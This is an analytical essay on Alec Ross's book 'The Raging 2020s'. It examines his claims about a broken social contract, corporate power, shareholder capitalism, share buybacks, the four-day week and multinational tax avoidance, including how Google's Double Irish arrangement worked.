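# Alec Ross's "The Raging 2020s" and its call for a new social contract

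## What does Alec Ross say has broken, and are companies now as powerful as states?

*The Raging 2020s: Companies, Countries, People – and the Fight for Our Future* is a 2021 book by the American writer Alec Ross about the balance of power between business, government and citizens. Ross was senior adviser for innovation to Hillary Clinton for four years while she was US Secretary of State. He then wrote *The Industries of the Future* (2016), a bestseller on robotics, genomics and other coming technologies. He teaches at the University of Bologna's business school and is a board partner at the venture capital firm Amplo. According to a short biography from the German Marshall Fund, *Alec Ross* (2021), he also sits on the boards of companies in technology, finance and manufacturing.

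Ross defines the social contract as the written and unwritten rules that divide rights, duties and power among citizens, government and business. On his website, he says companies have the power to shape daily life, governments have the power to make companies comply, and the people have the power to choose their leaders. He argues that this balance has broken down. Publishers Weekly's *The Raging 2020s* (2021) lists globalisation, deregulation and the climate crisis as his causes. Kirkus Reviews' *The Raging 2020s* (2021) gives more weight to his charge that government ceded authority to corporations, which act in their own interest, face no effective labour movement and escape much of their tax.

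### When the contract began

The description on Ross's website dates the social contract back 150 years, to about 1870. Watson's reader review, also titled *The Raging 2020s*, instead traces the book's account of a decline from the years after the Second World War, when companies supported communities across the United States and organised labour was at its peak.

Ross dates the origin of the social contract to the nineteenth century. In an interview with Görlach in *Technology, AI and ethics*, some time before the book came out, he traced the welfare state to work that began in the 1850s. He credited Otto von Bismarck, united Germany's first chancellor, among others, and said the resulting contract had held for "the better part of a hundred and fifty years". The summary of a later talk at Aspen Ideas gives the same order of events: industrial revolution, terrible working conditions, revolts,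 then laws to protect workers. Ross treats the post-war decades as the contract's high point and measures its decline from there.

A hundred and fifty years overstates how long the full contract lasted, though. In the Görlach interview, Ross listed its contents as a minimum wage, the 40-hour week, environmental controls, youth labour laws and free schooling to 18. Bismarck's insurance laws date from the 1880s, but Congress set the first lasting federal minimum wage only in 1938, and most American women could not vote for president until 1920. The full set of terms existed for a few decades in the mid-twentieth century. Restoring them would mean bringing back an unusual period, which is harder than repairing a long-standing norm.

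Ross also used to describe the triangle differently, speaking to Görlach of the state, capital and labour. The description of the book replaces labour with "the people", whose power is the vote. Watson and Kirkus Reviews both report that the book discusses unions, but strikes and collective bargaining have no obvious place in a scheme where citizens influence companies only through governments.

### Engels' Pause

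Ross borrows the term "Engels' Pause" from economic history to describe the gap between an old social contract and a new one. The term refers to the period of early British industrialisation when output per worker grew much faster than wages. The economic historian Robert Allen coined it in a 2009 paper, naming it after Friedrich Engels, who had described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. Allen estimated that output per worker grew 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew 12%. The worst period came after 1800, when output per worker rose 37% in four decades while wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. From 1840 to 1900, wages grew faster than output, with real wages rising 123% and output per worker 90%.

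Ross told Görlach that the dislocation of 1800 to 1840 produced communism, then the revolutions of 1848 and a reassertion of authoritarian rule, and then, over decades, the welfare state. He thought a similar dislocation had been going on for about 20 years, and he named Trump, Putin, Erdoğan and Orbán among the signs that the authoritarian phase had returned. "I think that model will probably hold again," he said.

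The comparison is fair as a description of pay. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank close to the unions, calculated that US productivity rose 61.8% between 1979 and 2020, while the hourly pay of typical workers rose 17.5%. Other economists find a smaller gap when they use a different price index or define the typical worker differently. In Carnegie Council's *Technological Progress, with Simon Johnson*, Johnson, an economist, said that the benefits of industry spread broadly only after the 1850s. He added that if he and his co-author had written their book in 1980, they would have declared the problem solved.

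The way the Pause ended weakens the comparison. In Allen's explanation, the new machines raised the demand for capital, so profits took a larger share of income. Factory owners reinvested those profits, and by mid-century the stock of capital had caught up with what the technology required. Wages then began to rise with productivity, about forty years before Bismarck's insurance laws and in a different country. Unions and legislation may well have kept the later gains widely shared, but Allen's model explains why wages began to rise without relying on either.

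The political history also fits Ross's account only loosely. The revolutions of 1848 broke out in Paris, Vienna, Berlin and the Italian cities, but Britain, where the Pause happened, had none. Bismarck introduced social insurance during the same years he outlawed socialist organisations, so in Germany one government was responsible for both authoritarian rule and the welfare state, which Ross treats as successive stages. The hardship also differs in degree, since Ross himself told Görlach that displaced American workers mostly moved sideways or took a step back, and did not plummet into unemployment or poverty. Allen's figures support Ross on how long wages can lag behind output, but give little support to the idea that a rewritten contract ends the lag.

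### The missing $50 trillion

To show what the present lag has cost workers, Ross writes that if American inequality had stayed constant for forty years, those below the 90th percentile would have received $50 trillion more, "an additional $1,100 every single month for every single worker" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews).

The numbers match a 2020 study by Carter Price and Kathryn Edwards at RAND, an American research institute. Price and Edwards calculated what people at each level of income would have earned if their incomes had grown as fast as the economy per person from 1975 on, as they roughly had in the first decades after the war. They then subtracted what people actually earned. The shortfall for everyone below the 90th percentile was $2.5 trillion in 2018 and $47 trillion in total from 1975 to 2018. Writing in *Time* that September, the entrepreneur Nick Hanauer and the union organiser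 David Rolf extended the total to $50 trillion by early 2020 and converted the yearly gap to $1,144 a month per worker. Price's 2025 update puts the total at $79 trillion through 2023, including $3.9 trillion in that last year. Most of the increase comes from the five added years and five years of inflation.

Ross's two figures should not be combined, because they cover different periods. The monthly amount comes from a single year's gap of $2.5 trillion. Dividing that gap by $13,728 (twelve times $1,144) gives 182 million people, well above the roughly 156 million Americans who had jobs in 2018. Divided among the roughly 140 million jobholders below the 90th percentile, the same gap is nearly $1,500 a month. The $50 trillion covers about 45 years and, shared among an average of some 110 million workers over that time, is about $840 a month. Ross's figure of $1,144 "every single month" is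 therefore too high for the period as a whole and too low for its end, though the order of magnitude is right.

Price and Edwards calculated the sum by holding total growth fixed and dividing it differently. They did not show that any policy would have produced that division, or that the economy would have grown as fast under it. Their starting point, the mid-1970s, was also close to the low point of American inequality in the twentieth century.

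The larger dispute is over what counts as income. RAND's estimate uses taxable income, which leaves out most government benefits and employer-paid health insurance, both of which have grown a great deal since 1975. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman allocated all national income across the population and found that the top 1%'s share before tax roughly doubled, from about 11% in 1980 to 20% in 2014. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, in a 2024 paper using the same kind of tax records, found a much smaller rise before tax and hardly any change since the 1960s after taxes and benefits. The two teams still disagree, mainly about who receives the income that never appears on a tax return. Ross's $50 trillion is a reasonable estimate of how far market incomes have diverged, but it overstates the loss in what households had to live on.

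### Slow governments and quick companies

Ross supports his account of weak government partly with cases where a company did the state's job faster. Publishers Weekly quotes him as saying that Walmart's push for eco-friendly products, which began in 2007, proved that big retailers can "force a product off the shelves much faster than the government can". That year, for example, Walmart announced that within months its American stores would sell only concentrated liquid laundry detergent, which needs less water, plastic and transport. No manufacturer could do without Walmart's business, and none wanted to run two production lines, so the rest of the market followed.

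Pay offers a similar example. In November 2018 Amazon raised its minimum wage in the United States to $15 an hour, when the federal minimum had been $7.25 since 2009. Ellora Derenoncourt and colleagues later found that other employers in the same local labour markets raised their pay in response, so one firm's decision worked a little like a law. But Amazon could reverse it, and it put pressure only on employers that competed with Amazon for staff. And although the federal minimum had not changed, California had passed a law in 2016 to raise its own to $15 in stages.

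The relief effort after Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, is a plainer case of failure. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave a one-person firm a contract for 30 million meals, and the firm delivered 50,000. World Central Kitchen, the chef José Andrés's charity, worked faster and cooked more than three million. But it bought some of that food with FEMA's money, and only the federal government could have paid to rebuild the island's electricity grid.

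Political scientists have two terms for such failures of American government. Francis Fukuyama's "vetocracy" is a system in which so many people can block a decision that few decisions get through. Steven Teles's "kludgeocracy", from the programmer's word for a clumsy patch, is what develops instead, with layers of tax credits, grants and contracts doing indirectly and expensively what a simple programme could do directly. Kludgeocracy describes the FEMA contract well. Vetocracy explains the federal minimum wage less well, because a majority of the Senate, 58 of 100 members, voted against adding a $15 minimum to a relief bill in March 2021.

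Ross compares the American model with two foreign ones. China, in a passage Kirkus Reviews quotes, "seeks to build a surveillance state so total" that citizens cannot organise against it. In Watson's summary of the argument, people get social and financial stability in exchange. The Scandinavian countries have a cradle-to-grave welfare state. Both models show that a modern economy can run with a government that business does not intimidate. China, for example, stopped the stock market launch of Ant, the payments company, days before it was due in November 2020, and fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion the following spring.

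The Nordic countries complicate Ross's three-party scheme because much of the restraint on business there comes from organised labour. Denmark collects more than 40% of its GDP in tax, against about a quarter in the United States, and that pays for the safety net. But neither Denmark nor Sweden has a statutory minimum wage. Unions and employers' associations agree on minimum pay industry by industry, so a country that copied only the state's role would miss a large part of the arrangement.

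### "As powerful as countries"

According to Ross's website, global companies "are as powerful as countries" and govern people more than governments do on issues such as privacy and workers' rights. The American publisher's text, in Open Road Media's *The Raging 2020s*, makes a nearly as strong claim. The British publisher's text, in Penguin's *The Raging 2020s*, claims only that companies find it in their interest "to behave like nations", which is easier to defend.

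People who claim that companies are as powerful as states often compare a company's revenue with a country's GDP. GDP counts only the value that each producer adds, to avoid double-counting what producers buy from one another, while revenue includes those purchases. In the financial year to January 2025, Walmart took in $681 billion, slightly more than Belgium's GDP, but the goods it sold had cost it about $512 billion. The remaining $169 billion, which still includes bought-in services such as electricity and advertising, is closer to Kuwait's GDP. In 2002 the economists Paul De Grauwe and Filip Camerman made this correction to a well-known list in which 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were companies. The number fell to 37, most of them in the lower half. Stock market values are even more misleading. When the market value of Nvidia, the maker of AI chips, passed $5 trillion in October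 2025, headlines compared it with Germany's GDP, but a share price reflects all the profits that investors expect in future, while GDP is one year's output.

Even a correct comparison of size would not show what companies and states can make others do. A large company can set terms for suppliers, workers and customers, as Walmart and Amazon did. It can also own something others cannot do without, and lobby the people who hold state power. A state can tax, make rules that bind people who never agreed to them, and send someone to prison. Suppliers can leave Walmart, with some loss, but ending a business relationship does not free them from a court's jurisdiction.

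Ross's argument is well supported on privacy. The United States has no general federal privacy law. In April 2021 Apple in effect regulated an industry by requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking their users across other companies' services, a bigger change than Congress had made in years. Meta later estimated the cost to its revenue at $10 billion in 2022.

A company that controls infrastructure can have power over the state itself. On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin to decommission its Dragon spacecraft, then the only American vehicle in regular service that could carry astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA had no substitute ready. Musk withdrew the threat within hours. SpaceX also relied on the government as a customer, so each could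 seriously harm the other. Few companies before SpaceX had been in that position with a superpower.

The same year, by contrast, two governments decided whether Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in history, could sell its H20 chip in China, despite the company's lobbying. In April the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip there, although Nvidia had designed it to satisfy earlier export rules. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president in person, and in August the government let sales resume on condition that Nvidia hand over 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip.

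Taken literally, Ross's sentence is wrong about large states. It is much closer to the truth for a small country that depends on one employer or one network, and in areas where a legislature has chosen not to act. In those areas, a company's power lasts only until the legislature acts, so the argument is really about governments, and most of Ross's remedies are aimed at them.

### What Ross has said since about AI

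Ross has applied the three-party argument to artificial intelligence. In Creatori di Futuro's *Patetico il ruolo dell’Europa sull’Ai*, an Italian interview from about 2024, he described two models of technological development. In China, citizens give up political power to an authoritarian government that runs total surveillance and promises stability in return. In California, private companies carry out the surveillance and the public gives up financial power, which has created a global super-elite. He argued that neither model suits Europe, which needs its own social contract to keep companies, government and citizens in balance.

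Still, he was far from hostile to the companies. He said that Nvidia's dynamism deserved celebration, and he called Europe's preference for regulating AI over building it "pathetic and embarrassing". He thought Europe needed fewer lawyers, politicians and philosophers writing AI rules, and more engineers and venture capitalists. He is a venture capitalist himself, among other things. He wanted the technology giants to pay their fair share of tax before anyone talked of breaking them up. He had made a similar argument earlier, telling Görlach that companies should "pay a dollar of tax" before anyone contemplated a 70% top rate on the rich.

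Ross's more recent statements are less relevant to the social contract. In *Il sogno italiano deve ripartire con metodo*, Bertini (2026) interviewed him about a newer book, *The Italian Dream*, in which he complains that Italy takes refuge in its past. Ross wants more capital for growing firms and more responsibility for the young. According to Zazoom's *L’intelligenza artificiale può essere la bicicletta o la sedia a rotelle* (2026), he told a publishing conference in Milan on 3 December 2026 that AI could be either a bicycle or a wheelchair for journalism, and that natural deficiency worried him more than artificial intelligence.

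Others have applied the three-party frame more directly to AI. Perrigo (2025), in *In the Loop*, reported on an August 2025 meeting in Sweden where 18 people, from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, discussed what advanced AI would do to the social contract between working people, governments and corporations. One of the four statements they drafted was that AI would probably widen wealth and income inequality within countries.

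## Why does Ross want to end shareholder capitalism, and what would replace it?

Most of Ross's remedies target governments, but his most drastic one concerns how companies are run. At the end of the book, in a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he advocates "killing off shareholder capitalism", the practice of running a company chiefly to raise returns to its owners. Six months before publication, he told an Italian newspaper that under the alternative, stakeholder capitalism, the people and things a business affects also count, including workers, customers and the environment (Rastelli, *Questi furiosi anni Venti*, 2021). He said he believed in capitalism and free markets and did not blame the big companies. He objected that capital had grown stronger than labour, which he linked to rising inequality and stagnant wages.

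### Friedman's case for profit

In Watson's summary, the book traces the trouble to the economist Milton Friedman, who in the early 1960s popularised the idea that shareholders come first. Friedman made the argument in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) and then, for a much larger audience, in a 1970 article for *The New York Times Magazine*. Hoffman (2025) quotes the article's best-known line, that "there is one and only one social responsibility of business", which is to increase profits within the rules of the game. Those rules required open competition without deception or fraud, and in 1970 Friedman included a society's ethical customs as well as its laws. The idea predates Friedman, since in 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered Henry Ford to pay a dividend because a business exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders.

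Friedman reasoned that a manager works for the owners and spends their money. If the manager of a steelworks cuts pollution further than the law requires, purely for the good of society, the shareholders pay through lower returns, the customers through higher prices or the workers through lower wages. Friedman argued that the manager has in effect levied a tax and decided how to spend it. He thought those were jobs for an elected government, which has a legislature and courts to check it, and not for an unelected manager with no special knowledge of how much cleaner air is worth. He did not object to owners giving away their own money, or to a company paying for amenities in a town where it needed to recruit.

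Another argument for shareholder capitalism is that it keeps managers accountable. Shareholders have the legal right to give managers orders, as a sympathetic account of Friedman in Fortune (2022) noted, and they bear the consequences of those orders. A manager who answers to five groups can excuse almost any result by saying it served one of them.

The weakest part of Friedman's case is its picture of government. Luigi Zingales, the Chicago economist who introduced ProMarket's *Milton Friedman 50 years later* (2020), a collection of 28 essays on Friedman's article, has set out two conditions for Friedman to be right. Companies must be too small to influence prices or rules, and the state must be able to deal with harms such as pollution by itself. A company that lobbies to weaken a pollution law and then defends itself by saying it complies with that law meets neither condition. Ross argues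 that government ceded authority to business, which in Friedman's terms means that companies now write the rules of the game.

### From doctrine to executive pay

Friedman gave boards a goal but no method for making managers pursue it. In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling described managers as agents whose interests differ from those of the owners. In 1990, Jensen and Kevin Murphy calculated that the chief executive of a large American company became only $3.25 richer for every $1,000 the company gained in value. They proposed paying executives more like owners. Boards did so with shares and share options, which give the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Congress unintentionally encouraged this in 1993, when it stopped companies from deducting executive salaries above $1 million from taxable profit but exempted pay linked to performance.

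The Economic Policy Institute calculates that chief executives of the largest American firms earned 21 times as much as a typical worker in 1965 and 281 times as much in 2024, with shares and options making up more than three-quarters of their pay. Paying executives this way goes further than Friedman's article, which was about profit. Executives with options have a reason to care about the share price on the day they can sell them, and a company can raise earnings per share without earning any more.

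### How buybacks work

According to Angus Deaton's *New York Times* review, excerpted on Book Marks, Ross favours banning or taxing share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares. Deaton objects that Ross never makes clear how this would help.

Before 1982, an American company that bought back large amounts of its own stock on the market risked a charge of manipulating the price. That year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 10b-18. The economist Lenore Palladino told Congress in *Examining Corporate Priorities* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) that the rule lets a company make buybacks of up to 25% of its average daily trading volume without liability for manipulation. Exceeding the limit creates no presumption of guilt, and the SEC did not collect the data needed to detect violations of it. The SEC adopted a fuller disclosure rule in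 2023, but a federal appeals court struck it down that December. Palladino and Lazonick (2021), in *Regulating Stock Buybacks*, put the decade's buybacks at $6.3 trillion.

Suppose a firm earns $50 million a year and has 100 million shares trading at $10 each, for a market value of $1 billion. It spends $100 million of spare cash to buy back and cancel 10 million shares.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
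| Annual profit | $50 million | $50 million |
| Shares | 100 million | 90 million |
| Earnings per share | $0.50 | about $0.56 |
| Value of the firm | $1 billion | $900 million |
| Value per share | $10 | $10 |

Earnings per share have risen 11% although profit has not changed. The shareholders are no richer, because the firm has $100 million less in the bank. But a chief executive whose bonus depends on earnings of $0.55 a share now receives the bonus. If the cash had been earning 4%, rather than nothing as assumed here, profit would fall to $46 million, ignoring tax, and earnings per share would reach only $0.51.

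Some American firms do use buybacks this way. Heitor Almeida, Vyacheslav Fos and Mathias Kronlund (2016) compared companies about to narrowly miss analysts' forecasts for earnings per share with companies about to narrowly beat them. Those about to miss were much more likely to buy back shares, and they went on to cut jobs and investment. In Britain, by contrast, the accountancy firm PwC told the government in 2019 that it had found no large listed company that used a buyback to reach a bonus target it would otherwise have missed. The American result is good evidence that companies close to a threshold abuse buybacks, but it is weak evidence about the many buybacks by companies that had more cash than they could use.

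The standard defence of buybacks is that shareholders reinvest this surplus cash. Fortune (2019) argued that this moves money from old companies with few good projects to the industries of the future. Between 2007 and 2016, companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, paid out 96% of their profits in dividends and buybacks. Jesse Fried and Charles Wang calculated that the figure falls to 41% after subtracting the new shares that companies issued and including smaller public companies.

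Critics of buybacks sometimes overstate the loss to workers. Senator Cory Booker said on the podcast Pitchfork Economics that S&P 500 companies had put 91% of their earnings into buybacks and dividends between 2003 and 2012, leaving 9% for things like raises. Earnings are what remains after a company has paid its wages, so the 91% does not measure what was available for pay. A company could have paid its staff more and reported a lower profit, but a ban on buybacks would not make it do so, because it could raise its dividend instead. A higher minimum wage would do much more for low-paid workers, as another Fortune article argued in October 2019. Palladino and Lazonick, who want tighter rules, also warn that limits on buybacks are no "silver bullet".

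### What Ross would put in its place

According to Publishers Weekly, Ross's other reforms are a four-day working week, reasonable social safety nets and fair compensation, and improvement is possible by 2030. He also wants workers to have a stronger voice, and on Andrew Yang's podcast he discussed how they could represent themselves when unions are in decline.

Safety nets need legislation and tax revenue, which is one reason Ross gives so much attention to tax avoidance. A tax on buybacks also needs an act of Congress. Unions can organise under existing American law, but employers face little penalty for resisting them, and only about one worker in ten belongs to one, half the share in 1983. The Protecting the Right to Organize Act, which would have fined employers for illegal retaliation, passed the House of Representatives in March 2021 but did not pass the Senate. For most of 2025 the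 National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the existing law, had too few members to decide cases because President Trump had dismissed one.

Fair pay can come from a legal minimum, from bargaining or from an employer's decision. Only the employer's decision relies on goodwill, and a company's promise to consider its stakeholders relies on it too. At the end of an interview with Ross, the host of the *Work and Life* podcast also appealed to customers' goodwill, challenging listeners to buy from companies whose values they supported, even at a higher price.

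Ross's own model of stakeholder capitalism also depends largely on goodwill. He told Rastelli that Italy practises it more than other countries because many of its companies are family firms that answer to their local area and their employees. But these families are themselves powerful shareholders, and their sense of duty can end when the company is sold or inherited. Average real wages in Italy also fell about 3% between 1990 and 2020, while they rose in nearly every other rich country. Family ownership is only one of many possible causes, but it did not prevent the fall.

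Stakeholder capitalism is also in tension with Ross's complaint about corporate power. He wants governments to take decisions back from companies, which puts him close to Friedman on who should decide. If a board has to weigh wages, emissions and prices against one another, its managers make more political choices than before. The economist Dani Rodrik argued in an article excerpted by Harvard Kennedy School (2020) that stakeholder capitalism is supposed to let companies fill a gap left by weaker national regulation, but that the only workable solution is to make business itself more democratic.

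Ross can avoid the contradiction if the law either fixes the outcome, as a minimum wage does, or gives stakeholders votes. Germany takes the second approach, with workers electing half the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 employees and a third in many smaller ones. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) studied a 1994 reform that removed the one-third rule for newly formed stock corporations but kept it for existing ones. They compared firms founded just before and just after the change and found that worker directors had little or no effect on wages and that firms with them invested more. In 2018, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a similar law that would have let employees elect at least 40% of the directors of very large American companies, but Congress never voted on it.

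### The promise of 2019

A large voluntary experiment in stakeholder capitalism was already under way when Ross was writing. In 1997 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of leading American companies, had declared that management's paramount duty was to stockholders. In August 2019, 181 of its members signed a new statement promising to serve customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders. Naked Capitalism's *Milton Friedman Versus Stakeholder Capitalism* (2020) quotes its central phrase, "a fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders".

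Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, then both at Harvard Law School, looked for signs that the signatories had changed anything. They first contacted 173 of the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said the chief executive had made it without the board's approval. Since boards normally vote on major policy changes, Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the companies did not regard signing as one.

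In a second study, published in 2022, they read the governance documents of 128 listed American signatories over the two years after the statement. Many companies had updated their guidelines, but the changes generally did not improve the position of stakeholders, and most guidelines still put shareholders first. Directors' pay still depended heavily on the share price. When shareholders submitted more than 40 proposals asking how companies would carry out the promise, most of the companies replied that it required no changes.

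These studies show that signing did not change formal governance, but they did not measure how the companies treated their workers, which could have improved without any change to the bylaws. Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel therefore also examined how directors acted in more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms, in states whose laws expressly allow directors to consider stakeholders. The directors negotiated high prices for shareholders and often good terms for executives, but almost never protection for employees against dismissal. This is the most damaging of the three results for Ross's remedy, because these directors had legal permission to protect workers and a strong bargaining position.

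Defenders of stakeholder capitalism reply that the interests of shareholders and other stakeholders largely do not conflict. The Enterprise Engagement Alliance's *The Case Against Stakeholder Capitalism* (2022) assumes that a company must engage its other stakeholders to get the best long-run returns for shareholders. If so, a company can keep its share-based pay and still honour its promise to stakeholders. The best evidence for this comes from Alex Edmans, a finance professor who helped the alliance define the term. He found that the stocks of companies on a list of the best American employers beat those of their peers by 2.3 to 3.8 percentage points a year between 1984 and 2011. Colin Mayer of Oxford, responding directly to Bebchuk and Tallarita, also called the opposition between shareholders and stakeholders misconceived, and argued that companies should bind themselves to a purpose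 of solving problems profitably.

Edmans's evidence gives investors a good reason to value satisfied staff, and Friedman would have accepted it. But it does not help when interests conflict, for example when closing a factory would raise profits even in the long run. Ross needs his new contract to protect people in those cases.

### After the book

Congress adopted a mild version of one of Ross's remedies less than a year after publication. Since January 2023, listed American companies have paid a 1% tax on the shares they buy back, minus the value of new shares they issue. The firm in the example would owe at most $1 million on its $100 million purchase. Buybacks by S&P 500 companies fell from $923 billion in 2022 to $795 billion in 2023, then rose to a record $942 billion in 2024 and passed $1 trillion in the year to September 2025. The tax's effect is hard to isolate, since higher interest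 rates may explain the dip equally well. But S&P Dow Jones Indices estimated that the tax reduced these companies' 2024 operating earnings by only about 0.4%, too little to change many decisions. President Biden proposed raising the rate to 4%, but Congress did not act.

In January 2026 President Trump went further in one industry. He ordered the Pentagon, by executive order, to stop underperforming defence contractors from buying back shares or paying dividends, and to ensure that future contracts don't tie executives' bonuses to earnings per share raised by buybacks. The government could do this without a new law because it is the contractors' customer.

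Meanwhile, companies were retreating from their voluntary commitments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Shareholder Primacy?*, an early defence of the 2019 statement, argued that pension funds and other long-term investors had helped shift priorities towards environmental and social goals. But BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, supported 47% of shareholder proposals on those subjects in 2021 and less than 2% in the year to June 2025. The largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a climate group, around the start of 2025, and it closed that October. Walmart, Meta and others cut back their diversity programmes. The companies were partly responding to Republican officials, who had threatened lawsuits and withdrawn public money from firms with such policies.

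American company law has changed too, though not in the way Ross wanted. In March 2025 Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals between a company and its controlling owner, and narrowed their right to inspect its records. Two months later Texas let companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3%, for shareholders who sue directors on the company's behalf. Tesla, which had moved its legal home to Texas, adopted the 3% minimum within days, when a stake that size cost more than $30 billion.

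These laws shift power from outside shareholders to executives and controlling owners, and workers gain nothing. They also undercut Friedman's accountability argument, since owners who cannot sue or inspect the books have less control over managers. Foroohar (2022), in *The failures of stakeholder capitalism*, had already argued that reformers should think less about ratings and more about power. Her example was Elon Musk, who was preparing to sell a large block of Tesla shares to buy Twitter while Tesla scored above average on many measures of stakeholder capitalism.

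### The four-day week

The four-day week has better evidence behind it than Ross's other proposals for companies. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues (2025) followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries, including the United States and Britain, through a six-month trial with no cut in pay. The organisations first spent about eight weeks reorganising work, for example by dropping unnecessary meetings. Employees' working week fell by about five hours on average, less than a full day. Compared with 285 people at 12 companies that kept their normal hours, their burnout fell by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and their job satisfaction rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale. Sleep and mental health also improved, and the gains were larger for people whose hours fell more. About 90% of the organisations kept the shorter week after the trial.

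The comparison group makes this stronger than earlier trials that only measured people before and after. But the organisations volunteered, employees reported their own health, and companies weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Most were small, and many did office work, where cutting meetings can free up a day. A hospital ward or a supermarket checkout needs staff for every hour it is open, so a shorter week with the same pay means hiring more people.

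A law would cover those employers too. The 32-Hour Workweek Act, which the Congressional Progressive Caucus endorsed, would require overtime pay after 32 hours, according to American University's *Future or Fiction*. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced his own version in March 2024, which would phase in the change over four years and forbid employers to cut pay to match the shorter hours. Congress has passed neither bill. In 1956, Vice President Richard Nixon was already predicting a shorter week in the "not too distant" future, according to Maxwell School's *Benanav Speaks With the Washington Post About the Four-Day Workweek* (2024).

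## How do multinationals avoid tax, and has a global minimum tax stopped them?

Ross argues that the largest companies have learned to avoid paying for the safety nets he wants. According to Deaton's summary on Book Marks, tax havens and competition between countries have let multinationals, especially the big technology companies, escape tax in every country where they operate. Other people make up the difference. Kirkus Reviews quotes Ross's claim that if corporations paid their share, "of the people reading this book, 99 percent would pay less". On Andrew Yang's podcast, Ross discussed how a company like Starbucks can pay less federal tax than one of its baristas.

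Governments helped cause this by competing for profits that companies can move between countries. Writing for the IMF (2019), the journalist Nicholas Shaxson described a race to the bottom in which each country copies or outdoes the latest loophole, and average corporate tax rates have halved since 1985. Yet corporate tax revenue in the average rich country rose from about 2.5% of GDP in 1985 to about 3% in 2019, because profits grew and governments removed many deductions.

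### How a royalty moves a profit

A multinational is legally a group of separate companies, and each country taxes the profit of the companies inside its borders. The companies in a group trade with one another. If one charges another a high price, profit moves from the buyer to the seller, although the group earns nothing extra.

Suppose a subsidiary earns $100 million in a country that taxes profit at 25%. An affiliate in a country with no corporate tax owns the group's brand and software, and charges the subsidiary $90 million a year to use them. The subsidiary deducts this royalty from its taxable profit. The last column adds a 15% minimum tax, before any exemptions.

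| | No royalty | Royalty | Royalty and 15% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary's taxable profit | $100 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Tax at 25% | $25 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Affiliate's profit | $0 | $90 million | $90 million |
| Top-up tax | $0 | $0 | $13.5 million |
| Group's total tax | $25 million | $2.5 million | $16 million |

Tax law tries to prevent this by requiring affiliates to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. That works for steel or coffee, which have a market price, but the right to run Google's search engine has none because nobody else buys it. Tax authorities have to prove that the price is wrong, and as Third Bit's *International Tax Avoidance* (2026) notes, the companies hold the information the authorities would need.

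### The Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich

Ross's main case is Google. In his tax chapter he first imagines a pizza delivery driver who tries the same trick with invoices sent across town, and concludes that for such a person "the offshore world is out of your reach". Google had the lawyers and the foreign subsidiaries to do it, and from 2004 to 2019 it used an arrangement with four steps:

1. Google's American parent transferred the right to use its technology abroad to a company registered in Ireland but managed from Bermuda. Ireland then taxed such companies according to where their managers were, and Bermuda had no corporate tax.
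2. The Bermuda-managed company licensed the technology to a Dutch subsidiary with no employees, which licensed it to a second Irish company.
3. The second Irish company, which had a large staff in Dublin, sold advertising across Europe and beyond. It paid out most of its revenue in royalties to the Dutch subsidiary and paid Ireland's 12.5% tax on the small profit that remained.
4. The Dutch subsidiary sent the royalties on to Bermuda. Ireland would have taxed a direct payment to Bermuda, but it let payments to another EU country through, and the Netherlands did not tax royalties on their way out.

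Until the end of 2017, the United States generally taxed a company's foreign business profits only when the company brought them home, so Google could defer US tax by leaving the money in Bermuda.

In 2017, Google moved €19.9 billion through the Dutch subsidiary, according to a Reuters report reposted on Slashdot as *Google Shifted $23 Billion To Tax Haven Bermuda in 2017, Filing Shows*. Google had paid a single-digit tax rate on its profits outside the United States for more than a decade. Facebook, Pfizer, Coca-Cola and Cisco also used versions of the Double Irish.

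Ireland closed the scheme to new users in 2015 and gave existing users until the end of 2020. The Netherlands then put a 21.7% tax on royalties sent to low-tax countries. But Ross wrote that dozens of equally tricky manoeuvres remained, and that a replacement had appeared in Ireland as the Double Irish was being phased out.

He was partly right. Ireland lets a company that buys intellectual property, even from its own affiliate, deduct the cost from its profits for years afterwards. Boller, Luo and Sun (2024), in *The End of the Double Irish*, found that American firms moved their intellectual property out of traditional havens to Ireland and the United States, attracted by tax incentives in both. But Irish corporate tax revenue rose from under €5 billion in 2014 to about €28 billion in 2024, excluding a one-off payment from Apple. Closing the loophole did raise tax, but mostly for Ireland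 and much less for the countries where Google's advertisers and users lived.

### Google's defence

In early 2021 Google replied to critics in *Let's finalize an international tax deal*, arguing that the real question was where companies pay tax. It said that its effective tax rate over the previous decade had exceeded 20% of profits, in line with average statutory rates, and that about 80% of the tax had been due in the United States, where it developed most of its products.

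Google's figures and the critics' figures can both be correct. If a company pays 20% of its worldwide profit in tax, and four-fifths of that tax goes to the United States, all other governments receive only 4% of that profit. If it records half its profit abroad, its foreign tax rate is 8%. Google's average also includes a one-off American charge of about $10 billion in 2017, when Congress taxed profits that companies had accumulated overseas.

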